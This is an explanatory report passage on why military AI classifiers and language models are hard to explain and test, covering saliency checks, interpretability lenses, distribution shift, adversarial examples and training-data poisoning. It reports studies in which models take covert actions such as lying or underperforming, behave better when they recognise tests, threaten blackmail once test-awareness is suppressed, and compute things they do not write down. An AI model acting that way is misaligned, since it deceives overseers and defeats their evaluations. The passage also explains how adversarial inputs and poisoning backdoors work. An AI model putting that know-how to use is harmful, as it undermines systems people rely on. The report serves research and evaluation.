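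The Shapley values in the example are at least correct for the case they explain. Some saliency maps fail a much easier test, which checks whether the map changes when everything the model learned is removed (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*).

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested maps meant to show which parts of an image influenced a classifier's output. The test replaced the parameters of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. A fully randomised network cannot recognise anything, so a map that explained the trained network should change a great deal. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, but guided backpropagation, and a version of GradCAM combined with it, produced nearly the same maps however much of the network was random.

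Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. With several blocks of layers randomized, a person could still make out the photographed bird in the map. But the pattern of positive and negative values was no longer related to the original map's almost as soon as the top layers changed. The method multiplies the gradients by the picture, so the bird's outline survives even when the gradients are meaningless.

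Another test used new networks trained on pictures whose labels had been shuffled. These networks memorised more than 95% of the false labels but did no better than guessing on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned what the digit looked like.

Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without training, and found them strikingly similar. An officer who saw a neat outline around a truck could therefore be persuaded that the aircraft's classifier had found the right object, even if the classifier had almost no effect on the outline.

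How well particular methods work is less settled than the original results suggest. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the task. On pictures of several objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and gave a visibly different map for a random network. A more basic difficulty, which the paper also notes, is that nobody knows what the correct map for a real network looks like.

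Researchers have since used the same checks on other systems. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapted them to networks that locate objects in a picture, which are close to what the aircraft needs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) tested an image classifier built to show which patches of a picture its decisions depend on. Randomising the network changed the classifier's maps a lot, and the paper concludes that the highlighted regions are what the model uses. That conclusion is too strong for this test, which can expose a map that ignores the model. A map that passes may still leave out something important or fail to show what the model would use in other pictures.

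### A theorem about attributions

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) examines whether such explanations can support predictions. An attribution method gives each feature of an input, such as a pixel or a person's income, a number for its influence on the model's score. The paper's theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the numbers add up to the difference between the model's score for the input and its average score over a chosen baseline. It is linear if, when a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's number depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, and many users consider them more reliable for that reason.

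The main idea is easiest to see in a model with one feature. Completeness then fixes the attribution as

$$\phi=f(x)-\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[f(X)\big]$$

where $\mu$ is the baseline, for example the training data. Choose any behaviour near $x$, so that the score rises, falls or stays flat as the feature increases. Then raise or lower the function far from $x$ until the average makes $\phi$ equal to 0.3. Neural networks are flexible enough to do this for all three behaviours. An attribution of 0.3 therefore doesn't tell anyone whether a small increase in the feature would raise the score.

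The theorem states this as a test. Suppose a user has to decide from the attribution which of two behaviours a model has near $x$. Specificity is how reliably the user recognises models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is how reliably they recognise models with the other. Measured over the worst case,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A user who ignores the model and flips a coin does equally well, since both numbers are then 0.5.

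The theorem concerns all the models in a flexible class, and training may produce only well-behaved ones. It also doesn't apply to linear models, for which most attribution methods work. So Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. For each dataset they trained ten networks and picked 20 test examples. They then asked whether increasing a given feature would raise the score more than decreasing it, and whether the score responds much to that feature at all. To get the true answers, they ran each network on copies of the example with only that feature changed.

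SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods, including plain gradients and LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method did about as well as guessing.

The image result has limited relevance to analysts, because the questions were about single pixels and analysts usually care about whole regions. The results for tables are harder to dismiss, because they concern features with a clear meaning and nobody could know in advance which method would work for a new task. In one of the paper's examples of real use, researchers studying clinical trials took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect. The theorem shows that this inference can be wrong.

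### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead deciding exactly what you want to know, then running the model on inputs chosen to answer that question. For example, you can find out whether a watermark on an X-ray affects a diagnosis by changing the watermark many times and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

They also calculate how many runs this takes. Suppose a score can change at most $L$ times as fast as the feature. A user wants to know whether the score ever moves by at least $\varepsilon$ while the feature changes by up to $\delta$. With $n$ randomly chosen values of the feature, the user never raises a false alarm and detects a real effect with probability of at least

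$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With $L=1$, an effect of 1% and a feature change of up to 5%, five runs detect the effect at least 92% of the time. For ten pixels that can change together, Bilodeau and colleagues report that 90% detection takes roughly 20,000 runs. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of pixels, and a net over a truck would change thousands of pixels. Few engineers would also know a useful value of $L$ for a large network.

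Direct questions work well for a few features and small changes. They can't cover everything an opponent could do to a scene because there are too many inputs to try, which also limits tests of ordinary software. An explanation would help if it let one argument cover many inputs, as a readable line of code does. Researchers who study the inside of networks hope to find such explanations.

### Features and circuits inside a network

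At each layer, a network turns its input into a long list of numbers called activations. A single number often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation, called superposition, is that the network stores more features than it has numbers by representing them as overlapping patterns across the list.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate the patterns. It has a large dictionary of patterns $d_i$ and rebuilds each list of activations $h$ from a few of them:

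$$h\approx\hat h=\sum_i z_i d_i,\qquad \text{minimising}\quad \|h-\hat h\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|z_i|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many patterns. People then name each pattern by looking at the inputs that activate it strongly. One pattern in a language model responded to the Golden Gate Bridge.

To measure how much the dictionary captures, researchers can put the rebuilt activations back into the model. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) uses a score called loss recovered. It is 0% if the reconstruction does no better than replacing the activations with zeros, and 100% if it is perfect. Suppose a language model's average error is 2 normally, 10 with zeros and 2.4 with the reconstruction. Loss recovered is then

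$$\frac{10-2.4}{10-2}=95\%$$

That figure is an average over ordinary text, so the missing 5% could include whatever the model does in rare situations. The paper calls part of the leftover "dark matter" and suggests that much of it may be features the dictionary has not learned.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that some of the named patterns still mix several meanings and that others duplicate each other. A good reconstruction doesn't show that the model uses the patterns as their names suggest. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the hardest test of a pattern is whether editing it changes the model's behaviour as predicted.

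A circuit is a set of connected features that carry out a computation. Researchers can trace which earlier features led to a particular output and draw the result as a graph. Each graph describes one input, so the circuit that explains why the classifier marked this trailer may differ from the one the classifier uses at night.

### What the J-lens can read

The most detailed recent work on the internals of a commercial model comes from Anthropic. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes a method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, for finding activation patterns that make a language model more likely to produce a particular word, immediately or later in the text.

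At layer $\ell$, the method measures how a small change in the activations $h_\ell$ would affect the final layer. It averages this over many positions in 1,000 texts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

Averaging keeps the effects that are common to many contexts and removes those specific to one. To read the activations at a point in a text, researchers multiply them by $J_\ell$, then apply the model's normal final step, which turns activations into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words form a readable list.

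The team tested the lists by editing the activations. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8. Partway through, the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. This is much better evidence than a plausible map, because the researchers predicted the effect of a change and then observed it.

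The edits often failed on a wider set of questions. The team swapped countries, months, animals and numbers in 192 trials, and the model's top answer fitted the new concept in 76 of them, or 40%. Doubling the strength of the edit raised this to 101, or 53%. Failures were most common where the lens had detected the original concept only weakly.

The patterns that the lens finds never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in activations, which Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes as less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. This figure doesn't measure how much of the model's behaviour the patterns account for. In one experiment, the researchers split the internal representation of a concept into the part the lens could read, which held about 6–7% of its variation, and the rest. When they edited the readable part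 to substitute a new concept, that concept became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Equally large edits to the rest had this effect in only 5%.

Other behaviour hardly depends on these patterns. When the team suppressed the strongest of them throughout the text, the model's accuracy on problems that need several unspoken steps fell almost to zero, but it still answered multiple-choice questions and judged the sentiment of a text about as well as before. In another test, researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and replaced the model's "Spanish" pattern with its "French" one. The model named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to.

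Nobody can yet give a single figure for how much of a large model's behaviour these methods explain. Gurnee and colleagues can't predict which tasks will depend on the patterns they can read. They can't interpret some of the lists, and concepts without a one-word name may not appear clearly. They don't claim that monitoring these patterns is enough to detect a harmful plan, because well-practised behaviour may bypass the patterns.

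Inspecting a model can still reveal things its outputs do not. In a staged test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant that had the chance to blackmail an executive, and it never did. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When researchers removed these and related patterns, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. The edit may have disturbed other things too, but the result suggests that the good behaviour depended partly on signs that the situation was a test. An official who had seen only the test results would have trusted them too much.

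Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's study of its own models. The company has published code and a demonstration on open models, so outsiders can check the method. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes reproducing a small example on an open model. The lens would help less with the aircraft's classifier, because it depends on a model that can output thousands of different words, and the classifier outputs only a single score.

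### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. These steps are the easiest kind of explanation to read, and they can be part of the computation. In Anthropic's experiments, suppressing the readable patterns harmed Sonnet 4.5's results on school mathematics problems much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly. Writing out the steps apparently replaced computation that the model would otherwise have had to do internally.

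But a model can also compute things it never writes down. Researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to copy a sentence about a painting while working out $3^2-2$. The model wrote only the sentence, but the J-lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". Written reasoning can therefore be incomplete even when every line is true. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

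Suppose a later version of the aircraft used a language model to plan its route, and the model's output gave high winds as the reason for avoiding a valley. Engineers could check this by changing the wind forecast and seeing whether the route changed. If it didn't, the stated reason was wrong or incomplete. If it did, they would know that wind mattered in this case, but not how much it would matter relative to fuel or enemy radar on another day.

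### Models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones afterwards. One of her reasons is that a simple explanation of a complicated model has to be wrong for some inputs. If it always matched the model, people could use the explanation instead of the model. She also disputes the common belief that readable models must be less accurate, particularly for data in tables whose columns have a clear meaning.

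The two detectors support her case. When they are written as rules, "heat and shape" is plainly different from "heat or shape", and anyone can work out what each detector will do when a cue is missing. A decision tree does the same for longer chains of yes-or-no questions. Sheh and Monteath add that a tree's builders can record how the training data produced each branch. After a mistake, engineers could then find the training examples behind the branch that caused it and see which other inputs follow that branch.

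Size limits this advantage. People can follow any single path through a tree with 100,000 branches, but they can't keep the whole tree in mind, so a dangerous combination may be no easier to spot than in a large program.

Images are a harder problem. A decision tree has no good test to apply to individual pixels, because the brightness of one pixel reveals almost nothing about trucks, and the same truck covers different pixels when the aircraft turns. A tree could test heat and shape instead, but in practice another neural network has to find the shape in the pixels. Language is similarly difficult because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. For both kinds of data, designers can make part of a system readable but usually still need an opaque part to supply its inputs.

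That can still be worthwhile. On the surveillance aircraft, a readable model could check for engine trouble using temperature, vibration and fuel flow. The designers could also write a plain rule for following a vehicle: the classifier's score must exceed 0.8 in five pictures in a row, and the vehicle must be inside the patrol area. A reviewer could then work out whether the aircraft would follow a vehicle for any series of scores and positions, but not what score the classifier would give a truck under a new kind of netting.

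## Why does a model that passes its tests behave differently elsewhere?

The official who approves the surveillance aircraft will usually see one main result for its classifier, the percentage of pictures kept out of training that it classified correctly. That result is reliable only for pictures similar to those in the test. A distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use.

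The failure-rate formula for ordinary software also applies here, with $D(x)$ as the probability of meeting picture $x$ and $F(x)$ as 1 where the classifier gets it wrong. The error rates in testing and in use are

$$p_{\text{test}}=\sum_x D_{\text{test}}(x)\,F(x),\qquad p_{\text{use}}=\sum_x D_{\text{use}}(x)\,F(x)$$

The contractor froze the parameters before the tests, so $F$ is the same in both sums and only the mix of pictures changes. Training reduced the errors on pictures like the contractor's, but it didn't control what the classifier does with other pictures.

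### Fog, new sensors and new terrain

Fog can make the classifier miss a truck that a person can still see. Suppose an early layer detects the edge of a truck's roof by subtracting the road's brightness from the roof's, subtracting another 25, and turning negative results into zero. On a clear day the roof is 60 levels brighter than the road, so the layer passes on 35. If fog reduces the contrast to 30% of that, the difference is only 18, and the layer passes on zero, just as it would for an empty road. Training on foggy pictures might have lowered the cut-off of 25, but the training pictures were clear, and the layer already detected the roof in those.

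A new sensor can have a similar effect. Some infrared cameras show hot objects as white and others show them as black, so a warm engine can change from a bright spot to a dark one. The camera's height matters too, because a truck looks ten times as long from 10 metres as from 100.

Some changes in a model's inputs are gradual. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) lists dirt on sensors, changing landscapes in satellite images and updates to a sensor's software. An aircraft that passed its tests in spring could therefore perform worse by autumn, even if its classifier has not changed.

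A model's accuracy can fall sharply when conditions change. In *WiSE-OD* (2025), a benchmark for infrared object detectors, one model scored 77.6 on the original images, 52.5 when the images were out of focus and 7.9 in the snow condition. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data on Maven, a US military system that finds objects in imagery. Human analysts identified 84% of objects correctly, while Maven identified about 60%, and less than 30% in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures come from a 2024 Bloomberg report, so they may not describe the current system.

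### When targets are rare

The classifier's alarms can become much less reliable when trucks are rarer on patrol than in the test pictures, even if every truck looks exactly as it did in the tests.

Suppose the classifier marks 95% of the vehicles it meets (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 95% of other objects unmarked (its specificity). If a fraction $\pi$ of all objects are vehicles, the share of its alarms that are right is

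$$\frac{0.95\,\pi}{0.95\,\pi+0.05\,(1-\pi)}$$

For 10,000 objects, this gives:

| Vehicles among the objects | Vehicles marked | Other objects marked | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |

The model is the same in every row and classifies 95% of objects correctly each time. But when only one object in a hundred is a vehicle, the 5% of other objects it mistakes for vehicles outnumber the vehicles it finds. About five alarms in six are false, and commanders may start to ignore them, as the operators in GAO's review ignored an intrusion alarm that was always red. To make 95% of alarms right again, engineers would have to cut false alarms from one in 20 non-vehicles to about one in 2,000.

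The same classifier score also means something different when vehicles are more or less common than they were in the test. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of vehicles and other objects, and four out of five objects that score 0.8 are vehicles, which is odds of 4 to 1. If other objects outnumber vehicles 99 to 1 on patrol, the odds for the same score fall to 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%. Engineers can correct the scores if they know how common vehicles are, but on an unfamiliar road they may have to guess, and a single convoy can make the guess wrong.

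### Cues that held only in the training data

Suppose the contractor photographed its trucks driving on a dirt test track, and every truck raised a cloud of dust. The cloud is larger than the truck and easier to detect, so training may produce a classifier that mostly responds to dust. It would pass its tests, because the test pictures came from the same track. But it would miss trucks on a paved road, where there is little dust, and it might mistake a herd of goats on a dirt road for a truck.

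Researchers call such a cue a shortcut or a spurious correlation. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink surgeons had drawn around lesions they already considered cancerous. The ink reflected the surgeons' judgement, which may have drawn on information that wasn't in the picture. A model that ignored the ink could therefore do worse on the standard test, even though it would be more useful for new patients without ink marks.

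A higher test score can therefore lead a buyer to choose the worse model. Engineers can check whether the aircraft's classifier relies on dust by editing the dust out of some pictures and seeing whether its scores fall, but only if they already suspect dust.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

In the skin example, the test data favoured the wrong cue. D'Amour and colleagues focused more on cases where the data favour no particular cue. They call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the standard test but behave differently elsewhere.

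A small model for the aircraft shows how this happens. It has two inputs, one for a truck's shape and one for its shadow, and its score is

$$s = w_1\cdot\text{shape}+w_2\cdot\text{shadow}$$

All the training pictures come from sunny days. Both inputs are 1 when there is a truck and 0 when there isn't, so any weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly. Because the inputs are always equal, each training step changes both weights by the same amount. If the weights start at 0.6 and −0.2, training adds 0.3 to each, and they end at 0.9 and 0.1. If they start at 0.1 and 0.3, they end at 0.4 and 0.6.

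The two models differed only in their random starting values, and both give every truck in a sunny test set a score of 1. Under cloud the shadow input is 0, so the score is $w_1$, which is 0.9 in one model and 0.4 in the other. With a threshold of 0.8, the first model still finds every truck and the second finds none.

To see whether this happens in real networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the same pictures. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting values and other random choices in training. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger model that had already learned from a much bigger collection of pictures. They tested all the copies on ordinary pictures, on badly degraded versions of those pictures, and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The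 table gives the average percentage of correct answers, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 copies scored almost the same on the standard test, but their scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures. A copy's standard score was also a poor predictor of its score on the degraded pictures, so a buyer could not have found the most robust copy by choosing the one with the best standard score.

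Average accuracy fell by much more than the copies differed from each other in accuracy, so for these classifiers the change in the pictures was a bigger problem than the choice of seed. But the averages don't show all of the disagreement between copies. Two ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for about 51% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 25% of standard pictures of the same kinds of object.

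The researchers found the same pattern in a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten versions and tested them on pictures from a type of camera not used in training. The versions differed more on the new camera than on the standard test. Two had nearly identical confidence scores for the four familiar cameras but clearly different ones for the new camera.

When a contractor retrains the aircraft's classifier, the new version can match the old one's score on the standard test and still behave differently in fog. A field trial of the old version is therefore weaker evidence about the new one than their equal scores suggest.

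### The missile detector and the Marines

Two stories often come up in discussions of military AI. Both are anecdotes, and neither comes with a published test report.

In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a recent experiment with a targeting program. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program first received data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant, then from another that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said that the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but that its confidence was 90%.

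The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so Simpson's account doesn't show which change lowered the accuracy. He also gave no sample size. He was describing a test with a different sensor, not a combat mission, though Air Force Times later described the 25% as accuracy in "real conditions". He blamed the training data, not the algorithm, and still thought the Air Force should pursue the technology.

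The high confidence is less strange than it sounds. Many classifiers turn a weighted sum $z$ into a score with the formula

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If $z$ is 2.2, the score is 0.90. If a new sensor produces stronger signals and doubles $z$, the score rises to 0.99, even if the signals come from bright rocks. The formula doesn't measure how familiar the picture is. The National Academies concluded that AI models cannot reliably detect when inputs fall outside the range of their training data.

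The other story is about a person detector from a DARPA programme. Phil Root, a DARPA official, told it to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who included it in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, engineers spent six days collecting data as Marines walked around in front of the system. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a fir tree in front of him.

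If the story is accurate, the detector had learned what walking people look like, and the Marines deliberately avoided looking that way, as an enemy would. But the six days of training data came from one squad, and Scharre said the result did not reflect what AI could do in 2023. So although the story illustrates the mechanism well, it is weak evidence of how often current systems fail.

### Measured results on aerial and military images

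Better evidence comes from experiments that change the training data and keep the test the same. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) at the Dutch research organisation TNO trained a vehicle detector on infrared drone images from three public datasets and tested it on two others. One, Kust4K, looked similar to the training images. In the other, VTUAV, the drone flew 5 to 20 metres above the ground, much lower than in most of the training images.

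The scores below are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. A detector scores higher when it finds more of the vehicles, raises fewer false alarms and marks each vehicle's position more accurately.

| Training images | Original test sets | Kust4K | VTUAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original datasets only | 63.3 | 50.8 | 25.6 |
| With real infrared images from the new dataset added | 63.8 | 67.5 | 52.3 |

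The drop from 63.3 to 25.6 doesn't measure the effect of the shift alone, because some test sets are harder than others. Comparing scores within each column is fairer. On VTUAV, adding suitable training images doubled the score, so most of the missing performance was due to the training data, not the difficulty of the test images. On the original test sets, the same addition made almost no difference, so an official who saw only those results could not have known which detector would do better on VTUAV.

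*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of detectors trained on civilian pictures. The test used non-public footage recorded in France and Norway for a European Defence Fund project. It shows people, cars and military vehicles, including T-72 tanks, sometimes in snow or partly behind trees. The best detector scored 29.3% when a detection counted as correct if its box overlapped the true one by at least half. On a stricter measure, no detector exceeded 10% for small objects seen from the air, and detecting those is the main job of a surveillance aircraft.

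Some of these low scores overstate the problem. A detector could find a tank but lose credit because the box it drew left out the gun barrel. The detectors also did much better on people and vehicles that filled a large part of the picture. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on military images is still crucial. That is plausible, but they did not train a detector on such images for comparison, so their results don't show how much it would help.

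Many published scores come from tests without any such change. *SULAND v2* (2026), a study of drones that look for landmines on the ground, notes that few studies in its field explicitly test detectors under changed conditions, although new soil, light or vegetation can make them fail. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, point out that a model can reach level 7 on the Pentagon's nine-level scale of technical maturity, which requires demonstrating a prototype in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data.

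### Language models that recognise tests

Language models have similar problems. D'Amour and colleagues used BERT, an early language model, to train 100 versions of a program that judges whether two sentences have similar meanings. All the versions did about equally well on the standard test, but some linked professions to men or women much more strongly than others.

Unlike image classifiers, newer models may pick up signs that they are being tested, which makes them harder to test. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, studied this with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow written rules against covert actions, such as lying to a user or secretly doing badly on a task. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

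The model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. The researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them, so they couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests. Anthropic's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives similar evidence. The model threatened blackmail in some runs after researchers removed internal patterns representing concepts such as "fake" and "fictional".

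For whoever has to approve such a model, the test itself has become a shortcut cue. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 0.1% of cases when it recognises a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the measured rate is

$$0.9\times0.1\%+0.1\times5\%=0.59\%$$

If only 10% of real tasks look like tests to the model, the rate in use is

$$0.1\times0.1\%+0.9\times5\%=4.51\%$$

The numbers are invented, but they show why running more of the same tests wouldn't help. A million runs would measure the 0.59% very precisely, but that figure would still be wrong for real use. More realistic tests would help, but testers would also need evidence that the model doesn't distinguish the tests from real use.

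The Pentagon has already bought access to such models. In 2025 it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and in December it opened GenAI.mil, a service for its staff that started with Google's Gemini. Suppliers and versions change quickly, so these announcements don't show which models its staff use today. A model that drafts office documents carries much less risk than an agent that can change settings on a military network.

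### Does more training data solve the problem?

Many engineers would blame these failures on small or narrow training sets and expect larger, more varied ones to fix them. The evidence supports much of this. BiT, which was trained on far more pictures than ResNet-50, correctly classified 52% of ObjectNet, compared with 26% for ResNet-50, and 56% of pixelated pictures, compared with 20%. BiT was also a larger model, so the extra data may not explain all of the improvement. Liezenga and colleagues likewise found that larger detectors did better on military footage.

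However, more data did not remove the differences between copies. On pictures with altered contrast, the BiT copies were much more accurate on average than the ResNet-50 copies, but they varied more from copy to copy.

The kind of data can matter more than the amount. Eker and colleagues started with nearly 25,000 pairs of colour and infrared images, some of which they kept for testing. Adding infrared images for the VTUAV dataset, taken from only 1,028 pairs, doubled the score on that dataset. Training on the wrong kind of data can even lower a model's score. When Liezenga and colleagues trained one detector further on civilian drone pictures, its score on military footage shot from the air rose from 17.5% to 27.1%, but its score on footage shot from the ground fell from 26.9% to 18.9%.

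Suitable pictures are often hard to get. The Air Force can't film Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle, as civilian engineers can with pedestrians. Developers can sometimes adapt a detector to a new place without a full set of labelled pictures from there. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025), a study with the US Army Research Laboratory, reports improvements of 4–23% over training on the original data alone.

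Artificial pictures can also help. Eker and colleagues used image generators to turn ordinary colour pictures from the new datasets into imitation infrared ones. The best generator overall raised the detector's VTUAV score from 25.6 to 38.4, and combining its images with plain grey versions of the colour pictures raised it to about 40. Real infrared images gave 52.3. Another generator sometimes moved the vehicles, so the labels no longer matched, and the detector did worse than with no added pictures.

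A generator can't reliably recover heat that a colour picture doesn't show, such as the warmth of an engine that has just stopped. The method also needs pictures of the new place. The contractor could use it to prepare the aircraft's classifier for a road already photographed in colour, but not for a kind of netting nobody has seen yet.

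## How can an adversary exploit behaviour that designers cannot explain?

Fog and new terrain lower a classifier's accuracy by accident, but an opponent can search for the changes that lower it most, including ones that would almost never happen by chance. Opponents can also tamper with a model before anyone installs it, or copy it to practise attacks on the copy. If a system contains a language model, they can write text that the model treats as an instruction.

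### Small changes with chosen signs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, often slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. A linear model shows why slight changes can be enough. It takes a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, each with a brightness $x_i$ between 0 and 1, and computes a weighted sum:

$$s=\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} w_i x_i$$

Every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. Suppose the model marks a vehicle when the score is above 0, and a picture of a truck scores 5.

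Now change every pixel by 0.01, up or down, which is too little for a person to notice. Each change moves the score by 0.001. If a coin toss decides each direction, most of the movements cancel out, and the typical total is

$$\sqrt{10{,}000}\times 0.001=0.1$$

An opponent who knows the weights can instead darken the pixels with positive weights and brighten the others. Every change then pushes the score down, and the total is

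$$10{,}000\times 0.001=10$$

The truck's score falls from 5 to −5, and the model misses it.

Testing with random noise would almost never reveal this, because the chance that random changes of this size move the score by even 1 is less than one in $10^{21}$. The gap widens with larger pictures, since the total effect of random changes grows with the square root of the number of pixels, while that of chosen changes grows in proportion to the number of pixels.

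A neural network behaves roughly like a linear model when the changes to its input are small enough, with the gradient at each pixel in place of the weight. The simplest saliency maps display these gradients. *Quantum-Enhanced Adversarial Robustness in Artificial Intelligence* (Sen, 2026) surveys attacks that use gradients in this way.

The attack works even though the linear model is completely readable. But designers who can read the weights can add up their sizes and find that the worst case is 10. Nobody can find a large network's worst case just by reading its parameters. Some methods calculate a guaranteed limit, but the National Academies reported in 2023 that these covered only restricted cases, often needed excessive computing and tended to make the model less accurate, although newer versions were improving.

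The opponent needs the weights, or at least their signs, to do this calculation. Without them, the opponent can work out an attack on a similar model and hope that it also works on the target. Adversarial examples often transfer between models in this way, so the National Academies warned that an attack that seems to need full access may succeed against a model the attacker has never seen.

Someone standing on the road also can't set each pixel separately. A painted pattern has to work at different distances and angles, which usually requires larger, more visible changes. *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a T-shirt with a printed pattern that hides its wearer from a person detector. Other people can see the pattern but have no reason to think it matters.

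### Adversarial training

The most common defence is adversarial training. Engineers attack the model while they are training it and add the altered pictures, with correct labels, to the training data. If an opponent can change each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$, the most that the linear model's score can move is

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i|$$

Adversarial training therefore favours models in which this sum is small. If a model used only 100 of the pixels, with a weight of 1 for each, its output could change by at most 1 instead of 10. But the model would ignore the other 9,900 pixels and might miss trucks that the original model found.

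Real networks show a similar trade-off. The National Academies found that performance often falls as robustness improves, and that nobody understood the trade-off well even on standard test data. Sen's survey, published three years later, lists much the same problems: defences need a lot of computation, reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs and fail against attackers who adapt. The survey reports no new experiments, so it is weak evidence about the best current defences.

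Engineers also have to choose which attacks to train against. A model that withstands changes of 0.01 per pixel is not guaranteed to withstand a net that changes a few hundred pixels completely. The National Academies concluded that defences trained on known attacks are not effective against new ones.

DARPA set up the Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019 to look for more general defences. The programme paid for research on why models are vulnerable and for free tools that let engineers attack their own models. These tools help expose weak defences, but a model that withstands their attacks may still fail against a new one.

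### Poisoned training data

Poisoning means tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The attacker doesn't need to see the model. Language models learn from public web pages, so anyone who can publish a page might get text into the training data. The surveillance aircraft's contractor might train the classifier on a public set of pictures that an opponent has altered. If the contractor later retrains it on patrol footage, the opponent can also influence it by staging scenes on the road.

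Souly, Rando and colleagues measured how much poisoned text an attacker needs in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). The team came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training data. The documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase and to write normally otherwise.

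The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Earlier research assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would be about 155,000 documents of the same length.

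A linear model suggests why clean text doesn't dilute the poison much. Let the input $t$ be 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, with a weight $w_t$. If $\ell'$ is the rate at which the penalty changes with the score, each training step changes the weight by

$$-\eta\,\ell'\,t$$

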